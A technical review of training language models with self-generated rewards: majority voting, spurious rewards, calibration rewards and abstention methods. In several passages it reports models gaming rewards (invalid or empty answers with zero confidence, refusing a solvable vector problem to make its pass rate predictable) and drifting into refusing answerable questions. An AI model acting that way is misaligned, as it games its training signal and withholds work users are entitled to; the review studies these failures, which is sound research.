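A majority vote over a model's own answers contains no outside information about the question. If the most common answer is wrong, training rewards it, and the model could become certain of it, as the sharpening theorem describes. Yet training on votes can also correct answers that the model used to get wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH500, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the majority of 64 answers was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of the 66, or 20%, compared with about 7% that would change through resampling alone. Only 3 of the 68 problems with a right majority became wrong.

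Wilson and colleagues argue that wrong majority answers often do little harm at first because each update combines many questions. Unrelated errors largely cancel out, but errors that push the model the same way on every question add up.

### How errors cancel

A question's gradient is the direction in which its rewards push the model's parameters. GRPO sums the gradients of all the questions in a batch and makes a single update to the parameters, which all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In batches of eight, it caused 3 to 30%, depending on the model.

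A wrong vote therefore matters mainly through what it adds to the batch's summed gradient. If 76 questions in a batch have wrong votes and the resulting gradient errors point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about √76, or 9, times as long as one error, compared with 76 times if they all point the same way. The gradients from correct answers share a component, so their sum grows faster than the sum of unrelated errors.

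Wilson and colleagues describe the difference between the two updates with two quantities. Shrinkage is the part of the gold-answer update that the majority-vote update lacks, and it acts like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is the part of the majority-vote update at right angles to the gold-answer update, and it changes the model in ways that gold answers would not. In symbols,

G_vote = (1 − β)G_gold + E

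where β is the shrinkage and E the misdirection. If R is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

(1 − β)/√((1 − β)² + R²)

A cosine of 1 means that the updates point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. When a fraction ε of the B questions in a batch have a wrong majority,

R² = ε(s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e]/[1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

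Here s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of one question's error and of its gold-answer gradient. The average alignment between different questions' errors is ρ_e, and the average alignment between their gold-answer gradients is ρ_g. Each is zero when the directions are unrelated. The table shows R when 30% of majorities are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, which is close to its value for Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with a right majority.

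| Questions per batch | R if errors are unrelated | R if errors are as aligned as gold-answer gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors at any error rate, but shared errors leave a floor, here 0.30.

A wrong majority answer can also leave most rewards correct. Suppose two of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer, one is right and five give other wrong answers. The vote is wrong, but those five rollouts still correctly receive zero reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that only 37% of the majority answers at the start of one TTRL run were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. This protection weakens as the model's answers become more consistent. If seven of the eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer, at least seven rewards are wrong.

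### Comparing votes with gold answers on five models

Wilson and colleagues compared the two rewards by computing both updates from the same rollouts. Much of each gradient is specific to its question, so even two gold-answer updates differ when they come from different questions. They therefore split the questions into halves, compared the majority-vote update on one half with the gold-answer update on the other, and corrected for this noise. The last column estimates the cosine similarity between the two updates for an unlimited number of questions, and sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

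| Model | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

On all five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within error. The intervals for Llama are wide, though, and even a cosine of 0.92 would mean the updates were 23° apart.

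These figures leave out questions where the rollouts were all right or all wrong, because gold answers give no update there. The vote can still change the model when all the rollouts are wrong but some agree. Including such questions for Qwen3-4B-Base hardly changed the corrected cosine (0.985), but it raised R in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75. By the formula above, this lowers the cosine for that batch from 0.93 to about 0.89.

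In a further test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues kept the number of wrong rewards the same and changed only which rollouts received them. They flipped some of the gold-answer rewards, either at random or by choosing the longest correct rollouts and the shortest wrong ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
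| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If each reward r is flipped at random with probability ε, its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant ε, so a 20% flip rate shrinks the expected update to 60% of its size but preserves its direction. The length rule favours short rollouts on every question, so its errors accumulate and the update points slightly away from the correct direction.

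The same comparison included a reward that, like EMPO, rewards each answer on average in proportion to its share. It picked a rollout at random and rewarded every rollout with the same answer. This reward's corrected cosine was 0.96, with an interval that excludes 1, compared with 1.00 for the majority vote. EMPO favors common answers on every question, including those where the majority is right, so its errors have more in common. Self-certainty scored 0.97 on this model after a correction for length, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

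### Twenty steps of training

Training with majority voting and training with gold answers can produce different final models even if both push the model in the same direction at each step. After 20 steps, majority voting had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH500 by 23.7 points, and gold answers had raised it by 26.2. But maj@64, the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers, rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with gold answers. Voting therefore achieved about 90% of the gold-answer gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64. It mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more often.

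Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, so noise within each batch is probably not the cause. Errors may instead accumulate from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold-answer gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. By the same arithmetic as for batches, at a similarity of 0.03 the component that the errors share starts to dominate their sum after about 33 steps, but the run lasted only 26.

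The training evidence is also narrow. Wilson and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, with two runs per reward, and did not analyse the sharp rise in token entropy after step 15 of the majority-vote run. By step 20 of that run, the gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy had grown from 9 to 15 points, but it stayed at 9 to 10 points in the gold-answer run. Such a gap also widens before collapse in longer runs.

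### Training on labels that are mostly wrong

To test how much label error models can tolerate, Rahman and colleagues replaced the gold answers to some of 2,048 training questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, did worse once half the labels were wrong.

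Flipping each reward with 70% probability would reverse the expected update. Replacing a correct label with a wrong one does less damage, because rollouts with any other wrong answer still get zero reward. Llama's training reward barely changed with the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones. A version of Llama given extra mathematical pretraining and then trained on reasoning traces did improve with 70% of labels wrong, so tolerance of wrong labels depends on earlier training as well as on the model family.

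Wrong labels still reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which labels taken from the model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were counted as wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. However, 16.4% of the supposed mistakes were correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the gold answer or the checker.

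He and colleagues tested majority voting in an extreme case. They sampled 64 answers to each question in the *DAPO* collection and selected 32 questions on which a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. During training, the majority answer from eight rollouts was right on one or two questions in a few early steps and on none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved, and the model did not collapse.

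In a smaller experiment, separate copies of the model were each trained on one of six problems, with a reward for confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. The answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. These were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so a small change was probably enough to correct them. Cancellation between questions can't explain this result, since each batch contained only one question. Training on a wrong answer must also have strengthened something useful on other problems, such as general confidence or the tendency to give a readable final answer.

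### Whether Qwen improves under almost any reward

Perhaps the content of the votes matters little because nearly any reward brings out what Qwen models learned in pretraining. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used five rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH500.

| A rollout earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| It matches the gold answer | 29.1 |
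| It matches the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains any boxed answer | 13.8 |

The last reward, which depends only on format, gave about half the gain of majority voting. The same control would help in judging EMPO. To explain the result with wrong labels, Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the labels were close to the right answer, and that a rollout has to reach a readable answer to match any label.

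The gains mostly disappeared on other models. OLMo models improved substantially only with gold answers, and Llama models often got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, gold answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Some of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its MATH500 answers included code, which it had no way to run, and these answers were much more accurate than the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised that share above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's by 28.6 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4% from an irrelevant prompt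 alone. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat alternatives that need no training, such as a prompt with worked examples, before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

It is harder to explain how random rewards strengthen a useful habit, since their average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping, which restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with the same model, and that the model often improved without clipping. They propose that accurate models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers are rewarded by chance. In their formula, however, random rewards on average remove all of the advantage that gold answers would give to correct rollouts, however accurate the model is.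 The proposal can therefore explain why accurate models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

Contaminated benchmarks are another possible cause. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the problems were therefore probably in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

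But contamination is not the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, gave random rewards to checkpoints of OLMo-2 and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. Checkpoints from early pretraining barely improved, but some runs from later checkpoints improved greatly. One later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training on questions made of random tokens, as long as the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The 68.5% came from the best of 32 runs, so it may not be typical. Since the questions had no answers, the model could only have learned to use abilities it already had.

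This explanation weakens the evidence from training more than the evidence from gradients. The Wilson study trained only a Qwen model, and the share of readable answers in the gold-answer run rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps, so some of the early gain came from better formatting. But the update from a purely random reward did not consistently align with the gold-answer update, while the update from majority voting aligned with it on Llama models too.

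The two rewards may agree partly because of format, since both give zero to a rollout without a readable answer. Wilson and colleagues did not include a reward for giving any boxed answer, right or wrong, in their comparison. If such a reward also had a cosine near 1, the agreement would be weak evidence that training on votes teaches a model correct mathematics.

### Why longer runs still collapse

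The runs that stayed stable and the runs that collapsed differed in several ways at once:

| Majority-vote run | Questions available | Steps | Times the model saw each question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, Qwen3-4B-Base | 29,000 | 20 | Less than once | Improved |
| He, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17,000 | About 1,000 | About 4 | Collapsed |
| Rahman, Qwen2.5-3B on science | 1,024 | About 500 | About 30 | Collapsed |
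| He, wrong majorities | 32 | 600 | 600 | Improved, no collapse |

The simplest difference is that Wilson's run ended long before the stage at which the others collapsed, and scattered answers give less protection as training continues. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps. Batch size may also matter. Wilson's batches had 256 questions, while the other runs used 32 to 64, and unrelated errors cancel less completely in smaller batches.

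Longer training alone would not cause collapse if errors stayed as unrelated as they were in the first 20 steps, because the correct signal adds up faster. But the errors probably become more alike as training continues. When Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer 0 to every science question, that one error earned full reward on all of them, much as the length rule favoured short rollouts everywhere. A misconception that affects many questions could have the same effect from the start of training, so mathematics with scattered mistakes is a favourable case for voting.

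Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same questions, yet the 32-question run repeated its questions the most and did not collapse. The model learned the wrong answers to those questions, but as with other small sets, updates probably stopped once its rollouts agreed, before the errors could spread to other questions.

Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how closely errors align throughout a large run and a small one. If it is right, alignment should rise before accuracy falls in the large run and stay low in the small one.

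## Rewards that penalise misplaced confidence

Rewards for agreement, self-certainty or low entropy make a model more confident whether it is right or wrong. A reward for accurate confidence instead favours stating 90% on answers that are right nine times out of ten, and penalises stating 90% on answers that are right half the time. This requires gold answers to check the model's answers against. Yang and colleagues' paper has "confidence calibration" in its title, but its method does not reward accurate confidence in this sense, because the reward depends only on a vote.

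### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, a wrong guess gets the same reward as "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, so guessing has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

GRPO turns this difference into an update. Suppose seven of eight rollouts answer "I don't know" and one guesses. If the guess is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the other rollouts gets −0.38. If it is wrong, all eight rewards are 0, so the question produces no update. Training therefore sometimes favours guessing over answering "I don't know", and never the reverse.

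### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for judging weather forecasts in 1950.

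| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. To see that this one is, suppose an answer is right with probability p. The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the expected reward for any other q, so the model does best by stating its actual probability of being right. If it is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 0.6 and 0.27 when it states 0.9. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

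RLCR rewards improvement on hard questions less than improvement on easy ones, because the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer. Raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a right-or-wrong reward, both improvements add 0.1. Heckel and colleagues' prompt weights, by contrast, favour hard questions.

Some proper scoring rules fail when combined with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, which has no lower limit, gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If a right answer also adds 1 and the model states its true probability p of being right, the expected total reward is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%. On such questions, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving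 an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, because the total is then 0.

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could instead give an invalid answer with confidence 0. When trained with the Brier score, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, which resulted in zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The failure did not occur on ordinary questions, where the model reached 59.5% accuracy with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

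Leaving out the correctness term causes the same collapse. When Damani and colleagues continued training a capable model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

### What RLCR gained

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. To measure expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

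| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error, with accuracy about one point lower than under a right-or-wrong reward. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE of 0.37 at 63% accuracy, the same ECE it would have if it stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was lower than the base model's only because its accuracy had risen towards its inflated confidence.

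A model can have a low ECE without its confidence being informative. If it were right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, with a mean squared error of 0.24. RLCR's error was modestly lower, at 0.21. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the confidence stated by the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The average probability that the latter model gave its answer tokens had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR on HotpotQA, at 0.72, but was badly calibrated.

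The reward improved calibration more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty did. Prompting the ordinary model for this analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, which shortened its average response from 249 tokens to 113.

On mathematics, RLCR matched ordinary training in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), but it requires training and running a second large model. On HotpotQA, RLCR also lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2 and from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

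### Why GRPO becomes overconfident about random outcomes

Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec show why this omission can matter in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). They used the logarithmic score as the reward to train models to predict events that even a well-informed forecaster can't be certain about, such as the result of a biological experiment.

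Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half of a group's rollouts predict 0.6 and half predict 0.8. Both predictions are off by 0.1, so neither should gain on average. If the reward is based on the Brier score and advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation, the rollouts that predict 0.8 have an advantage of +0.06 when the event happens and −0.14 when it does not. Their average advantage is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.

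Dividing by the standard deviation turns these advantages into +1 and −1, so they no longer reflect that an overconfident prediction loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. The average advantage of predicting 0.8 is now 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours 0.8. The same arithmetic favours 0.9 over 0.8, and so on up to the highest prediction available. If the event happens less than half the time, predictions move towards zero instead.

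Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with PPO and with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. Unlike GRPO, neither PPO nor RLOO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. They first tested the methods on simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes". They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a measured trait of the cell.

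| Training method | ECE, simulated questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the simulated questions, the model trained with GRPO predicted either 1% or 99% for every category. Accuracy hardly differed between methods because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so a benchmark that reports accuracy alone would not reveal these extreme predictions. Changing the clipping limits made almost no difference.

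A similar bias could arise with mathematical answers, although they are not random in this sense. When all the rollouts for a question give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, just as all predictions of one event share its outcome. If 70% of the model's unanimous answers are right but it cannot distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones, dividing by the standard deviation would push its confidence in all of them towards 100%.

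### Adding "uncertain" as a third response

A model can decline to answer instead of stating its confidence as a number. One rule gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ = 1 and 82% when λ = 4.5.

Training may not find this threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proved that the model drifts towards refusing everything under certain conditions, mainly that answering every question would lose points on average. Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, learning to refuse the hard ones also makes it refuse those it can answer. If π is the probability of answering, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty are both proportional to π(1 − π). The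 KL penalty therefore has less effect as π approaches zero, which is when it is needed to make the model answer again. Meanwhile the average reward rises from a negative value to zero, which looks like progress.

In experiments by Che and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions that it could still solve. GRPO adds another distortion when answers become rare. If only one rollout in eight answers, and it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty λ is 1 or 4.5, so the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50% whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question with a stated confidence, under a proper scoring rule, and applying the threshold only after training.

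*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps "uncertain" as a response but changes how GRPO rewards it. The paper starts with a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed bonus r for "uncertain". Under GRPO, "uncertain" then has a positive advantage only when the accuracy of the rollouts that give an answer is below r. With r = 0.5, the model should therefore answer the questions it usually gets right and decline the rest.

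The same bonus made some models output "uncertain" too rarely and others too often. Qwen3-8B was usually right on the mathematics questions, so training discouraged "uncertain" and its share of responses stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was usually wrong, and with a bonus of 0.5 or more it ended up outputting "uncertain" for every training question. A smaller bonus does not fix this on the hardest questions, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the bonus's size. If two rollouts are "uncertain" and six are wrong, each "uncertain" rollout has an advantage of +1.73 whether the bonus is 0.2 or 0.8.

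UCPO (uncertainty-aware policy optimization) separates the two decisions:

1. It discards groups that do not contain both a right and a wrong answer.
2. It normalises the rewards of right and wrong rollouts among themselves, ignoring "uncertain".
3. It gives each "uncertain" rollout the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor γ.

If P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain rollouts, the default factor is

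γ = (1 − P_u)·P_w/(P_u + P_w) − P_u·P_r/(P_r + P_w)

The first term encourages answering "uncertain" when errors are common and few rollouts answer "uncertain". The second discourages it when many rollouts answer "uncertain" and the other answers are mostly right. The table shows the advantage of an "uncertain" rollout in three groups of eight rollouts, before UCPO's adjustment for small groups.

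| Right, wrong, uncertain | Fixed bonus of 0.5 | UCPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | −0.44 | +0.31 |
| 1, 5, 2 | +0.71 | +1.10 |
| 1, 1, 6 | 0 | −0.34 |

UCPO prevents both extremes, but it does not give the model a clear rule for when to answer. For each question, training pushes the model towards the share of "uncertain" responses at which γ is zero. By the formula, that share is 72% if a tenth of the committed answers are right, 44% if half are, and 22% if nine tenths are. A model with a fixed threshold would always decline in the first case and always answer in the last.

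Zeng and colleagues report accuracy on answered questions and a score that combines it with overall accuracy. Together these imply the following shares of all test questions:

| Model and test | GRPO: right / wrong / uncertain | UCPO: right / wrong / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 74% / 24% / 2% | 73% / 19% / 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, general multiple choice | 73% / 26% / 1% | 64% / 15% / 21% |
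| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 20% / 80% / 0% | 19% / 42% / 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, general multiple choice | 49% / 51% / 0% | 36% / 17% / 47% |

UCPO succeeded most clearly with Llama on mathematics, where it nearly halved the wrong answers and lost almost no right ones. On general questions, however, Qwen gave up about nine right answers per hundred questions to avoid eleven wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest that many of the lost answers were lucky guesses, since these tests are multiple-choice. The model trained with plain GRPO correctly answered 46% of the questions that UCPO declined, compared with 73% of all questions. The declined questions were therefore harder than average, but declining them helps only if a wrong answer does nearly as much harm as a right one does good.

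### Teaching abstention with semantic entropy

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of 2,000 questions ten times and measured the semantic entropy of its answers. They then trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions with high entropy and to repeat its usual answer to the rest. This is supervised fine-tuning on fixed targets, not reinforcement learning. The training needs no gold answers, but the researchers used some on a separate set to choose the entropy threshold.

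They scored each model by its distance from an ideal one that answers every question correctly. With I wrong answers and C right ones among N questions, the distance is

√{[I² + (N − C)²]/(2N²)}

A model that always abstains scores 0.71, and one that answers everything with 70% accuracy scores 0.30.

| Distance from the ideal (lower is better) | Before training | Trained to abstain where its answer was wrong | Trained on semantic entropy |
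|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sentence answers, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.364 |
| Full-sentence answers, other datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.428 |
| Short answers, other datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.473 |

The paper's headline reduction of 30.1% is relative to a method that measures entropy over exact wording, but the reduction in the same setting is 4% relative to the untrained model. The results in the table used a 70-billion-parameter model to judge which answers matched. With the smaller DeBERTa model as judge, the distance for full-sentence answers on the same dataset was 0.411, which is worse than before training. This training also reinforces any misconception that the model repeats every time, because such an answer has zero semantic entropy.

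A model trained this way can abstain too often on questions unlike those it was trained on. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) trained a Llama model with this method on fill-in-the-blank factual questions, then tested it on TriviaQA. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 24.0%, mostly because it declined to answer so many. Tjandra and colleagues saw no such failure, possibly because their training and test datasets were more similar.

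An and Xu's own method, FISCORE, scores each rollout separately, based on its answer and its label of "sure" or "unsure". A "sure" rollout earns a reward if at least five of the ten rollouts share its answer, and an "unsure" one if fewer do. Since the model could earn this reward by repeating one wrong answer, FISCORE adds a second reward for matching the gold answer. On TriviaQA, the model still answered 61.7% of questions correctly. On questions like those used for training, however, a method based on gold labels scored higher than FISCORE on An and Xu's combined measure of helpfulness and truthfulness (79.0 against 74.3).

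### Stating confidence before answering

RLCR's model states its confidence only after a complete answer, too late to avoid an attempt that is likely to fail. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the model to state its confidence first, so that a system could pass a hard question straight to a stronger model or a person. In their method, CoCA, each rollout begins with a stated confidence s, and the confidence tokens receive the reward −(s − p̂)², where p̂ is the group's pass rate. The answer tokens receive a separate reward for correctness, so the model isn't rewarded for answering badly to improve its confidence score.

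This separation addresses a failure that appeared when the researchers trained a model first for accuracy and then for confidence alone. When asked to find x so that two given vectors were parallel, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more context. By refusing to answer, it made its pass rate zero and therefore easy to predict.

CoCA divides by the standard deviation, but the bias should be milder than in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments because CoCA's target is a pass rate over many rollouts rather than a single yes-or-no outcome. When predictions lie close together, the division pulls confidence towards the median of a question's pass rates instead of their mean, and the two are usually similar.

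The model needs about 10 tokens to state its confidence, compared with 840 for RLCR on mathematics and about 9,500 for a majority vote. Because it states its confidence before answering, it cannot take its own working into account. Its AUROC was lower than RLCR's on mathematics (0.73 against 0.85), but higher on programming (0.74 against 0.67) and slightly higher on factual questions (0.70 against 0.67). Confidence is best stated before answering when it is used to decide which questions to attempt, and afterwards when it is used to decide which answers to trust.

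### Gold answers and new domains

All the reinforcement learning methods above need gold answers or observed outcomes. Replacing the gold answer with the majority answer among the model's rollouts would train the model to state how often its rollouts agree, and a misconception repeated across rollouts would earn the maximum reward when stated with full confidence.

With gold answers, a calibration reward can lower the model's confidence in such misconceptions even when a right-or-wrong reward has no effect. Suppose all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, seven with confidence 0.9 and one with 0.5. A right-or-wrong reward scores all eight the same, so it gives no update. RLCR gives the seven a reward of −0.81 and the other −0.25. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, their advantages are −0.07 and +0.49. The model learns to be less confident in that answer, but it does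 not learn the right one.

Needing gold answers would be less of a problem if a model could learn calibration in one domain and apply it in another. The table gives the ECE after training with a right-or-wrong reward and with a calibration reward.

| Method and training questions | Same domain | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 (six datasets) |
| RLCR, mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 (five datasets) |
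| CoCA, mathematics (7B model) | 0.46 → 0.10 | 0.23 → 0.16 (programming), 0.58 → 0.26 (factual questions) |

Calibration transfers partly to new domains. In most of them, the calibration reward removed about half of the miscalibration, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by 16 to 26 points on average. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model can assign high confidence to several contradictory answers. Abstention also transfers partly. A model trained with UCPO declined to answer 61% of the multiple-choice questions that lacked needed information or had no single right answer, while one trained with plain GRPO declined none. About a third of the UCPO model's refusals were mistaken.

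A low ECE in a new domain can also be a coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward looked well calibrated because it stated 85 to 100% confidence on every question and about 90% of its answers were right. Detecting this requires gold answers from the new domain and a measure such as AUROC alongside ECE. Scoring repeated errors separately, as Tan and colleagues did for semantic entropy, would also help, because a model could be well calibrated on average and still state high confidence in those errors.

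## Choosing which prompts need human labels

The calibration rewards above need a gold answer for every training question, whereas EMPO came close to GRPO's accuracy in mathematics without any. A developer can also pay for gold answers to only some questions and use uncertainty to choose which ones, an approach called active learning. A program ranks unlabelled items by uncertainty, and people label the most uncertain ones. The uncertainty can come from disagreement among one model's answers to the same question, or from differences in how several reward models score the same answer. The other items stay unlabelled, or an AI judge labels them.

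Active learning saves labels only if the model learns more from items it is uncertain about than from randomly chosen ones. In several recent studies it did not, and the largest reductions in labelling depended heavily on how the trainer handled the unlabelled items.

### A budget of 100 labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions, can afford gold answers for 100 of them, and samples eight answers to each question. All eight answers agree on 600 questions, but 60 of these unanimous answers are wrong. The answers differ on the other 400, and the most common answer is wrong on 160 of them. Assume that 60 of these 160 errors are among the 100 questions with the highest semantic entropy. The table shows how many wrong majority answers the developer would expect to find.

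| Use of the 100 labels | Errors found where answers differ | Unanimous errors found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 highest-entropy questions | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 70 high-entropy questions, 30 random unanimous ones | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| 100 random questions | 16 | 6 | 22 |

Selecting questions by disagreement finds the most errors but misses all 60 where the answers are unanimous. Questions with unanimous answers rank last, so the developer would have to buy 400 labels before reaching the first of them.

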